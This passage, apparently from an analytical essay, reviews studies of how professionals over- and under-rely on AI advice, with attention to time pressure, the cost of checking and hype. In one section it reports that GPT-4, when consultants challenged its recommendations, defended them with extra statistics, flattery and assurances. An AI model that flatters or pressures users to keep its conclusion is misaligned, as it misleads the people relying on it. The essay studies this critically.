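Professionals can also do worse than they should by rejecting a model's advice when it is right. The usual evidence is a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, which gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases, with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it (confidence interval 2 to 30).

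Some of the physicians may have seen the right answer and rejected it, but others may never have seen it. The researchers wrote the prompt when GPT-4 worked alone, whereas the physicians had to decide for themselves what to ask. A physician who typed a narrow question about one symptom might not have received the diagnosis that GPT-4 produced from the full case. The marking scheme also gave credit for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a model does at length and a physician in a hurry may not write down.

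An average that barely changes can also hide large effects in opposite directions. An earlier experiment, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, found that physicians were about as accurate with AI-generated lists of diagnoses (57.4%) as without them (56.3%). When the list contained the right diagnosis, physicians who saw it scored 84.1%, against 72.7% for those who didn't. When it lacked the right diagnosis, those who saw it scored 30.7%, against 38.6% for those who didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the pattern is what we would expect if correct lists helped physicians and incorrect ones misled them.

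The Pakistani trial that compared physicians with and without a language model had a very different result from Goh's. Its 58 physicians scored 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points. The paper presents this as support for AI training, but both groups were trained and only one had the model, so the gain measures the effect of having the model. These physicians also started from a much lower score than Goh's, which left more room for improvement. However, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

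In Spitzer's study, a radiologist who saw the step-by-step reasoning for all 20 cases would have made about as many errors through underreliance as through overreliance. GPT-4 was right in 16 cases, and she would have disagreed with it in 6 to 9% of those, which is one case or slightly more. It was wrong in four, and she would have agreed with it in 30% of those, also about one case. She was much more likely to mishandle a wrong diagnosis than a right one, but right ones were four times as common.

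Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. It also reports that in about three-quarters of studies on "algorithm aversion", people override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that highly trained experts do this most. This seems to conflict with the mammogram results, but the same radiologist may dismiss a correct suggestion about a scan she feels sure of and accept a wrong one about a scan that puzzles her.

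Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot, and a statistical classifier could barely tell them apart. The paper interprets this as strong evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments into their notes. That seems right, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot or if its assessments had mostly agreed with their own. The comparison also doesn't isolate cases where the chatbot was wrong.

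### Why better models leave harder errors

Most of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Deferring to models becomes more sensible as they improve. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 of 100 cases and a model in 70, and that their errors are unrelated. Only the doctor is right in 24 cases (80% of the 30 the model gets wrong), and only the model is right in 14 (70% of the 20 she gets wrong). If she knows only that they disagree, she should keep her own answer.

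Now suppose the model is right in 95 cases. When they disagree, the doctor is right in 4 cases and the model in 19. She should usually follow the model, and if she always did, she would make 5 errors instead of 20. Always following the model looked like automation bias with the first model, but it would be good practice with this one unless she could tell which cases the model had got wrong.

She may find that difficult because the remaining errors won't be a random sample. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' diagnoses with those of the admitting doctors for 158 patients with rare blood diseases. The models tended to do well where the doctors did well (a correlation of 0.57 to 0.65, depending on the measure). If she and the model struggle with the same patients, she will be unsure of herself in the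 cases where she needs to overrule it. In the extreme case, all five cases the model gets wrong would be among the 20 she would get wrong herself, and she would catch none of the model's errors by relying on her own judgement.

Checking also becomes less rewarding as models become more accurate. If each check takes five minutes and catches any error present, a doctor using the 70% model finds an error every 17 minutes on average. With a 95% model it takes 100 minutes, and with a 99% model more than eight hours. A doctor who has checked all morning and found nothing has some reason to think her time would be better spent on patients.

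A better model can make professionals seem more gullible while reducing the number of mistakes they make. Suppose one model gives a doctor 30 wrong answers and a better one gives her five. If she adopts 30% of the first model's wrong answers, she makes nine errors because of it. If she adopts 80% of the second model's, she makes four. She follows wrong advice at more than twice the rate, but fewer patients get a wrong diagnosis. Many clinics would welcome that, but it is less comforting for a lawyer, who may face sanctions for citing a single invented case.

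This is mostly arithmetic. None of these trials set out to vary the model's quality while keeping the professionals and cases the same, so we don't know how much follow rates rise as models improve.

### What expertise protects against

Subject knowledge helps professionals resist wrong advice when they can form their own answer. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study could read a mammogram well enough to see that some suggestions didn't fit. When the advice was wrong, they gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the beginners did, but most of their ratings were still incorrect.

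Yu and colleagues also tested how experience affects the way physicians use a model's diagnoses. Twenty-eight physicians, from those just past their residency to consultant haematologists, each diagnosed five cases. They answered once on their own, again after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and a third time after reading its reasoning. The suggestions made the less experienced physicians more accurate but did not significantly change the specialists' accuracy. When the list did not include the right disease, physicians often failed to improve, and some did worse. Junior staff therefore have the most to gain from a model, but the mammogram experiment suggests that they are also the most likely to follow its wrong advice.

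Expertise helps less when the error lies outside what the professional knows. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had practised for more than ten years on average, but their medical knowledge didn't help because the disease was invented. They needed to track recoveries across 60 patients and compare the treated with the untreated. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with research training might do better, though they didn't test it. Physicians can learn from a course on language models that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but not which of today's six recommendations is wrong.

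Professionals also have to use their expertise to catch a model's mistakes. The consultants who got the business problem wrong with GPT-4 worked for the same firm as those who solved it without the model. Access to GPT-4 was assigned at random, so many of those who got the problem wrong must have been able to find the answer in the interview notes.

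## Does time pressure make people check less?

The consultants who got the business problem wrong with GPT-4 could have found the answer in the interview notes, but reading notes takes time. Under a deadline that time is scarcer, so a professional might skip a check even if she knows the model makes mistakes. Skipping it may be careless or sensible, depending on how long the check takes and how much trouble it is likely to prevent.

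### When a check pays

On average, a check pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot whether a client qualifies for a tax relief. She could read the official guidance in ten minutes, which would cost $50 of her working time. If the chatbot is wrong and she doesn't notice, the mistake will cost $5,000. Reading the guidance would reveal a mistake 95% of the time. The check breaks even at an error rate of

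p = c / (d × L) = 50 / (0.95 × 5,000) ≈ 1.1%

so she should check if more than about one answer in 95 is wrong.

Now suppose she has a filing due that afternoon, and the ten minutes would come out of work worth three times as much. The check then costs $150, which raises the break-even error rate to about 3.2%. If the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, reading the guidance is worthwhile on a quiet day but not on this one. If she skips it, she will occasionally follow a wrong answer, which counts as overreliance, but her trust isn't misplaced, because she knows how often the chatbot is wrong.

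A colleague believes the chatbot is wrong only 0.5% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. He expects the check to save about $24 on average, so he skips it even on a quiet day. The check would actually save about $238, which is more than it costs even under the deadline. A later deadline would not fix this, because the problem is his belief about the chatbot.

A deadline can also make the check less effective. If the accountant is so rushed that she would miss half the errors, the $150 check is worth doing only when more than 6% of answers are wrong, so skipping it is the right choice at 5%.

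The result also depends on whose losses are counted. If an error would cost the client $4,000 and the accountant $1,000, the $50 check is worth it to the accountant only when the error rate is above 5.3%, but it is worth it to the two of them together when the rate is above 1.1%. Professional duties and sanctions can close that gap by making the accountant bear part of the client's loss.

People don't calculate whether a check is worth the effort before opening a reference book, and they skip some checks that take almost no effort. In Skitka's experiment, students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions with accurate instruments on the same screen, although they were also busy steering. Comparing a check's effort with its benefit is still useful for working out why people skip it. If they start checking when they get more time, lack of time was probably the obstacle. If they have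 all the time they want and still don't check, the reason must be something else, such as their beliefs, their habits or how little they have to lose.

### Thirty seconds and a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten.

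The first study had no time limit. In a university laboratory, 359 people tried seven puzzles each. 121 people worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which appeared beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, each with a short explanation.

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure probably includes many people who would have given the same wrong answer anyway, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones.

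The comparison with people who worked alone doesn't have this problem. They solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it. Wrong advice therefore lowered the share of puzzles solved by about 14 percentage points. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of what it told them was false.

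None of these people were in a hurry, and adding up the price of a bat and a ball takes only a few seconds, so a lack of time can't explain why so many of them accepted wrong answers. But they also had little to lose by being wrong, and may have felt that even a few seconds of arithmetic wasn't worth the effort.

For the second study, Shaw and Nave recruited 485 people, mostly online, and gave 228 of them 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle.

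| | No time limit | 30 seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Solved puzzles with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice after consulting it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after consulting it | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles, but it did not make them follow wrong advice more often. Accuracy fell by 13 points with the chatbot and 14 points without it, so the limit seems mainly to have affected how well people could reason or whether they could finish.

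Shaw and Nave scored a puzzle as wrong if time ran out, even if the participant had read the right answer and was still typing it after 30 seconds. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore be slow typing. Timeouts could also distort the follow rates, so the similarity between 74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose 10% of the timed consultations ended without an answer. If those count as not following, then people who did answer followed about 80% of the wrong advice, which is more than without the limit. If they count as following, the figure is about 69%, which is less.

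The chatbot may also have been more useful to people in a hurry. Under the time limit, people who consulted it at least twice during the study solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. If it was wrong half the time, that averages about 42%, compared with 34% for people who consulted it once or never. Without the limit, both groups solved about half. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but it is possible that a very unreliable chatbot is better than none when people have only 30 seconds to think.

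People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice, and the time limit didn't noticeably change this. That fits the example of the accountant's colleague, who skips the check on both quiet and busy days.

### When timers did increase overreliance

Time pressure had a clear effect in Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Lay people recruited online chose medicines for sick aliens, using a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules on the screen. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an effective but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time, with a brief reason for each recommendation. The researchers counted an answer as overreliance when it matched an AI recommendation that was not the best medicine.

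In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some of them with two timers on the screen. One counted down the 20 minutes and the other a recommended 60 seconds per alien. The second timer turned red at zero but didn't cut anyone off, so timeouts couldn't affect the results.

When the AI's recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, the timers raised overreliance from 41% to 59%. Participants also spent less time on each alien, 41 seconds instead of 76. Overreliance rose less, from 36% to 44%, among participants who had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation.

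Among people who saw the recommendation first, accuracy fell only slightly, from 77% without timers to 74% with them, because the AI was right more often than not. At the speeds they worked, a participant would score roughly 12 points in 20 minutes without timers and 22 with them, counting one point for the best medicine and half a point for the second best. Working faster was therefore worthwhile with imaginary patients, but in a real clinic the harm from a wrong prescription could outweigh the benefit.

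An earlier experiment by the same researchers had a less clear result. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Their overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. People who had worked against the timers tended to keep up the same pace after the timers disappeared, which may have hidden some of the effect. It also suggests that hurrying can become a habit.

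### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in images of tissue were tumour cells. More than half of the group had over 15 years' experience. Pathologists make these estimates at work because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Each participant estimated 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The AI was an image-recognition system rather than a language model, and its mistakes were real ones, not errors planted by the researchers.

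The researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. Pathologists abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, about 7% in each case. But they moved their estimates further towards the AI's with the countdown. Their average weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a version of the measure that always lies between 0 and 1.

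Both results can be true because most changes of mind don't cross the 25% line. Suppose a pathologist estimates 60% alone and the AI's estimate is 30%. She might settle on 50% if she has plenty of time and 40% if she has ten seconds. She would have relied more on the AI under time pressure, but neither answer counts as a reversal. With only 19 reversals in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real increase, say from 7% to 10%.

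When a reversal did happen, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The claim about frequency is as uncertain as the count of reversals, and the claim about severity rests on the same 38 cases. The errors varied so much from case to case that a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

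The pathologists may have been right to rely on the AI. Under the countdown, their average error was about 15 points when they worked alone and 12 points with the AI's help. They also had no practical way to check its estimates, because counting the cells by hand, though more accurate than estimating by eye, takes too long for routine work and far longer than ten seconds. When checking takes that long, moving partway towards the AI's estimate is a reasonable substitute.

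### Did people open the sources?

All of these experiments measure checking mainly by people's final answers. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, also recorded which documents people opened. They asked 393 people, recruited online, to imagine they were city councillors. A company that had contaminated the water supply was offering to help deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants were given seven documents, including a map, a newspaper article, a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet, and had to write an essay on whether the city should accept.

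Some participants had 10 minutes and others had 30. In an earlier trial run without a time limit, people took about 20 minutes on average. Participants had access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had all seven documents, for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time or not at all. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on how trustworthy a document was, and lost points for made-up content, repetition and writing errors.

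| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Whole time | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did best if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes did best if they started without it. There is strong evidence that the chatbot's effect depended on how much time people had, but weaker evidence of differences between particular groups. With 10 minutes, having the chatbot from the start was significantly better than getting it late, but not significantly better than never having it. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly. So it is plausible, but not established, that early access makes the work worse when there is plenty of time.

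The records of document use are more informative about checking. People with 30 minutes generally opened more documents than people with 10, especially while writing, but the increase was modest for those who had the chatbot from the start. Among people with 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for those without it. The chatbot users also remembered fewer of the documents' main points afterwards and were worse at judging which documents were trustworthy.

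More time made it easier to go back to the documents, but people who had started with the chatbot didn't go back much more often. Perhaps they thought they already knew what the documents contained. If so, a longer deadline won't lead people who start from a summary to check the sources much more, because they see no reason to spend the extra time on them.

Opening documents is an imperfect measure of checking the chatbot, because people without the chatbot had to open them to learn anything at all. Some of the gap is therefore ordinary reading. Zhi and colleagues also found no case of the chatbot misrepresenting a document in their testing. Users who skipped the documents may have missed arguments, but the experiment can't show that they would have missed false statements.

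### Raising the stakes instead

Deadlines make it harder to spare time for checking. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) also varied the loss from a mistake. In the study, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

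Every participant worked under three payment schemes. The first paid 50 cents for each correct answer. The second also deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer. The third paid the 50 cents only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. One group saw just the AI's verdict, another saw it with the influential words highlighted, and a third saw it with an explanation written by ChatGPT.

In Haduong and Smith's study, the type of pressure predicted how accurate people were overall, but it didn't significantly predict how often they took good advice or resisted bad advice. In those nonsignificant results, the time limit seemed to make people less discerning, particularly if they had explanations. Under the threat of losing money, which the researchers had expected to make people more discerning, participants in two of the three groups became slightly less likely to stick to a correct first answer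 when the AI was wrong.

The participants could do little with their extra motivation. People spot fake reviews in this collection only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and the participants had no hotel records to look at. In terms of the rule, d, the chance of finding an error, was close to zero, so even a larger loss gave them very little reason to check. The researchers had also guaranteed everyone at least $20 an hour, which may have made the fines matter less. By contrast, when Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them immediately whether they were right, people rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers, perhaps because they could work out the puzzles themselves.

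People spent about 30 seconds on each review when they had no limit, but only about 20 seconds under the 30-second limit, even though most of them could have kept almost the same pace. A visible clock may make people hurry more than the deadline requires, and a professional who feels rushed could similarly skip checks that she has time for.

### Why the results disagree

Earlier research on automation is also inconsistent. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Rice and colleagues in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and a 2022 experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less.

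The effect of time pressure may depend partly on whether people see the AI's advice before they have an answer of their own. People in a hurry may keep whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own, because reconsidering takes time. In Swaroop's experiment, timers raised overreliance by 18 points when the recommendation came first and by only 8 when people answered first. Swaroop and colleagues also describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people always answered first. Giving them less time to reconsider after they saw the AI's advice usually made them rely on it less.

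Consulting a chatbot uses up some of the time available. A pathologist sees the AI's estimate automatically, but a person with 30 seconds for a puzzle has to type a question, wait and read the reply. Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the chatbot slightly less often under the time limit. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, 38% of the people who had only 10 minutes and got the chatbot near the end made little or no use of it. A deadline can therefore reduce overreliance by making people less likely to use the chatbot, even if it also makes them less careful with the answers they do get.

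The results also depend on how much people were checking to begin with. Without a time limit, Shaw and Nave's participants already followed about three-quarters of the wrong answers they saw, so they may have been doing little checking that time pressure could reduce. Swaroop's participants followed 41% of the bad recommendations and spent more than a minute on each puzzle, so they were evidently doing a good deal of work that they could drop when the timers appeared.

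How researchers count reliance matters too. Among the pathologists, time pressure raised the weight of advice but left the number of reversals unchanged.

### Easy checks and hard ones

The effort needed to check an output probably also explains some of the disagreement, but none of these experiments varied that effort alone. Rosbach and colleagues note that people show automation bias even when they have only one task, and cite Lyell and colleagues' suggestion that the difficulty of verifying a system's output may be one reason.

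In Swaroop's study, participants could easily confirm that a second-best medicine treated the alien, but they had to work through the rest of the rules to discover that another would treat it better. Anyone who stopped after the first check would have given an inferior answer, even though they had checked correctly that the medicine worked.

A lawyer can do the same with a citation. Suppose that looking up whether a case exists costs her $10 of her time, and reading it to see whether it supports her argument costs $150. Each check would catch its kind of mistake 95% of the time, and a mistake of either kind would cost $5,000. The lookup is worthwhile if more than about 0.2% of citations are invented, and the reading is worthwhile if more than 3.2% misstate the case. If she thinks each kind of error affects 1% of citations, she will look up every case and read none. She would do the same if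 both checks cost three times as much, because the lookup would still be worthwhile if more than 0.6% of citations were invented.

If the rule holds, people under pressure will drop slow checks before quick ones. Most of the errors that get through would then be citations of real cases that don't say what the brief claims. None of the experiments here tested this prediction.

Some of Swaroop's results are consistent with a larger effect on difficult material. The researchers split participants into more and less reliant halves, and looked at those who got a mixture of the kinds of help under time pressure. On hard puzzles, the more reliant people scored 55% when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. On easy puzzles, the order made little difference to their accuracy. This evidence is tentative, because the researchers describe the analysis as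 exploratory and it involved only part of their sample.

### What do we know about professionals?

Most of these experiments can't show whether people checked badly or never checked. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting a model's answer with little scrutiny, but their data show only whether each person opened the chat and what they answered, not how closely they examined the chatbot's answer. The pathologists who reversed their judgments may also have checked badly or not at all.

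Swaroop and colleagues, and Haduong and Smith, recorded how long people took, which gives some indication of how much they checked. In both experiments, people spent less time on each item under the timers. But less time could also reflect faster reading or typing, and more time doesn't guarantee a good check. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of clinical annotation, the labelling of information in medical records, in which people spent longer on items where the AI's recommendation was wrong but were still less accurate on them. They may have sensed a problem without working out what it was.

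No experiment described here combines working professionals, a language model that makes mistakes, different time limits and a record of what people checked. Only Zhi and colleagues recorded which sources people opened, but their participants were members of the public using an apparently accurate chatbot. Rosbach and colleagues were the only ones to vary the time available to trained professionals, but they used an image-recognition system and did not record what participants checked. Trials that give all participants the same deadline can't show the effect of time pressure. The physicians in the Lahore trial had 75 minutes for six patients, but no second group had longer, so we can't tell whether they would have caught more of ChatGPT's errors with more time.

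There is little evidence that time pressure makes professionals check language models less. It is reasonable to infer this from how lay people behave when they already have a recommendation in front of them, but the experiments with chatbots don't show a clear increase in how often people follow wrong advice under time pressure. Lawyers' own accounts of haste are also inconclusive, because several of these lawyers had obtained extra time.

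Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because a clock is counting down on each one. A countdown forces everyone to hurry on every item, but a doctor with 40 notes to finish by the evening can approve 35 of them quickly and spend her time on the five that worry her. She might catch most of the serious errors this way with very little checking, but she will check the wrong notes if the model's mistakes are in ones that look routine.

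## How might the three causes act together?

A doctor's sense of which notes are routine depends partly on how often she expects the model to be wrong. Marketing and a chatbot's manner may both affect that expectation, so hype, anthropomorphism and automation bias could be steps in a single process.

### The proposed chain

Suppose a law firm buys a research tool because the vendor claims that it understands employment law. One of its solicitors has never tested the tool, so she expects few mistakes. She asks about a client's notice period. The tool gives a clear, courteous reply and handles her follow-up question sensibly, so she reads the answer as she would read advice from a knowledgeable colleague. She pastes it into a letter without opening the statute. The answer is slightly wrong, but nobody notices, so she remembers the tool as having worked and is a little less inclined to check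 next time.

In this account, marketing affects whether people adopt a tool and what they expect of it, anthropomorphism affects how they read its answers, and automation bias affects whether they check them. When they don't check, they miss errors that would show them their trust is misplaced.

### Do expectations change what professionals do?

The idea that marketing leads firms to adopt unreliable tools rests on a few lawyers' accounts. The evidence that expectations affect reliance is better, but it comes from lay people predicting the outcomes of speed dates.

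In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) used videos to try to change radiologists' expectations of AI. One group saw a video about AI's potential in diagnosis, a second saw one about its pitfalls, a third saw both sides, and a fourth saw no video. Each radiologist then scored 15 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a real AI. The videos made no significant difference to their errors. Across this experiment and a companion study of explanations, radiologists scored 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

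This study comes close to testing hype and automation bias together, because it combines a message about AI with wrong advice. But the 92 radiologists were split into seven groups of about 13, so a moderate effect of the videos could easily have gone undetected. A video about medical AI in general is also a weaker message than a vendor's claim about the product on the screen. And all the radiologists saw the wrong suggestions on the same images, so part of the 50-point gap may be because those images were harder.

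The best evidence that professionals check language models less when they expect more of them comes from a survey reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly for three examples each of that use. For each example, participants reported whether they had thought critically and how confident they were in the AI's ability to do the task and in their own. They reported critical thinking in 59% of the 936 usable examples.

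Critical thinking was less likely when confidence in the AI was higher. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds of thinking critically, so a 60% chance would fall to about 43%. Each extra point of self-confidence raised the odds by about 30%.

Lee and colleagues don't claim that confidence caused the difference. Checking could instead have affected confidence, because people who check and find mistakes will lose confidence in the AI. The confidence may also be justified. One participant didn't think critically when asking ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, which ChatGPT does well. Critical thinking in this survey also covered much more than verification, including writing a careful prompt. Only 114 participants described comparing the output with outside sources, and a few of those sources were other AI tools.

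Hype may still reduce critical thinking, even though people's general trust in generative AI did not predict whether they thought critically. Publicity presumably raises general trust most, and general trust could reduce checking by raising people's confidence in the AI on a particular task. If so, general trust would not predict anything further, because the analysis already accounted for that confidence. Lee and colleagues suggest something similar.

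*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. It describes a study of 223 dermatologists, which found that their general disposition to trust affected their overreliance indirectly, through their trust in the system they were using. Trust explained at most 24% of the variation in reliance. Romeo and Conti conclude that trust and task complexity are the main factors in automation bias, but their list of the systems tested includes no language model.

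### Why trust might not correct itself

If a solicitor counts every answer she didn't check as correct, and her checks catch every error, then

apparent error rate = true error rate × share of answers checked

Suppose a language model is wrong 10% of the time and a professional asks it 200 questions a month. In the first month she checks 50 answers and finds 5 errors. She divides the 5 errors by all 200 answers, gets an error rate of 2.5%, and decides she can check less. In the second month she checks 20 answers and finds 2 errors, and the same calculation gives 1%, although the model is still wrong 10% of the time.

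If she had divided by the number of answers she checked, she would have got 10% both times (5 out of 50, then 2 out of 20). The feedback loop therefore depends on this mistake, and it isn't clear how often professionals make it. One survey participant wrote that ChatGPT "usually gives good answers" to straightforward factual questions. That belief could be a result of the loop or a sound conclusion from experience.

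The nearest evidence from professionals is the experiment in which physicians followed a fictitious AI's labels so closely that they saw little that could have contradicted the labels. But the AI wasn't a language model, and the experiment didn't last for months.

Experience can also reduce trust. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) had 20 radiologists assess CT scans for lung nodules, first on their own and then with an AI's recommendations. Those who also saw explanations trusted the system less afterwards. Unlike the solicitor in the example, the radiologists had their own assessments to compare with the AI's. The group that saw explanations did not differ significantly from the other group in its use of the recommendations, although the sample was very small.

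The loop could just as easily produce underreliance, because someone who abandons a tool after one bad answer won't see its later good answers. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while people who saw its weaknesses first underestimated it.

| Step | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing leads firms to adopt a tool | Conjectured | Accounts from a few lawyers |
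| Claims about accuracy increase reliance | Shown in others | Lay people using a prediction model; no significant effect of videos on radiologists in the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues |
| A human-like manner makes answers seem more trustworthy | Shown in others, for ratings only | Experiments with synthetic voices and warm chatbots |
| People who expect few errors check less | Association shown in professionals, cause conjectured | Survey by Lee and colleagues |
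| Professionals follow wrong answers | Shown in professionals | Physicians given planted errors; consultants using GPT-4 |
| Unchecked errors keep trust too high | Conjectured | Physicians using a fictitious AI |

### Questioning the chatbot

A professional who does want to check a language model's answer may ask the model about it, which can't work as a check. People usually ask a colleague about advice that looks doubtful, and it is easy to treat a conversational tool the same way.

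Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and their colleagues logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive techniques in the replies. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 generated more statistics in its favour. When they pressed further, GPT-4 added apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but kept the same conclusion. Further challenges produced a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

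MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that so much unrequested data could overwhelm users and convince them to override their own expert judgement. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, says the research included 244 consultants, so the 72 consultants may be those who tried to validate the output.

"Persuasion" may be too strong a word for some of these replies. A consultant who asks why a brand is a good investment has requested arguments for it, and a model trained to follow requests will usually supply them. We also can't tell from the logs alone whether anyone changed their mind. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may respond differently to a challenge.

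A model that gave in more easily wouldn't necessarily be a better check. A lawyer in Lee and colleagues' survey complained that AI often invents material to support the user's argument. If a model's reply depends on how the user phrases the question, its agreement or resistance is weak evidence about the facts.

Asking a model about its own answer isn't verification because the reply comes from the same model, working from a conversation that already contains the answer. If it generated a wrong notice period because its training text covered the rule poorly, a second question doesn't add the statute. A confirmation is useful only if it is much more likely when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Suppose 20% of a tool's answers are wrong, and that when asked, it confirms 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The chance that a confirmed answer is wrong is

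(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

The solicitor has learned almost nothing, but she may feel that she has checked. Retractions aren't very informative either, since two-thirds of the answers the tool took back would have been right. If she looked up the statute instead, and the statute confirmed 98% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the chance of an error after a confirmation would fall to about 1.3%. She would get the same benefit if her question made the tool search for the statute and link to it, as long as she opened the link and read it.

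Anthropomorphism might therefore weaken checking even among people who intend to check, by making it seem reasonable to ask the chatbot instead of opening the source. This is a conjecture, and the consultants may have questioned GPT-4 simply because the chat window was already open.

### Three ways the causes could combine

The effects of the three causes might add up, with each reducing checking by the same amount whether or not the others are present. One cause might act by producing another, for example if hype makes people think that a tool understands its subject and they check its work less as a result. Or each cause might strengthen the effects of the others, so that an exaggerated claim does much more harm when the tool also has a human manner.

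A trial with eight groups could help tell these apart. Half the professionals would see an accurate advertisement for the tool and half an inflated one. Half would use a plain version of the tool and half a human-like one. Researchers can't assign automation bias to people, but they can create a condition that encourages it, so half would see the tool's answer before forming their own and half afterwards. The researchers would measure the share of answers for which people never opened the source. All the rates below are invented.

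| Advertisement | Manner | Tool's answer comes | Causes add up | Hype works through anthropomorphism | Each strengthens the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Plain | Second | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Inflated | Plain | Second | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Accurate | Human-like | Second | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| Inflated | Human-like | Second | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Accurate | Plain | First | 35% | 35% | 30% |
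| Inflated | Plain | First | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| Accurate | Human-like | First | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| Inflated | Human-like | First | 50% | 45% | 75% |

If the causes add up, the inflated advertisement always adds 10 points, the human-like manner 5 and seeing the tool's answer first 15.

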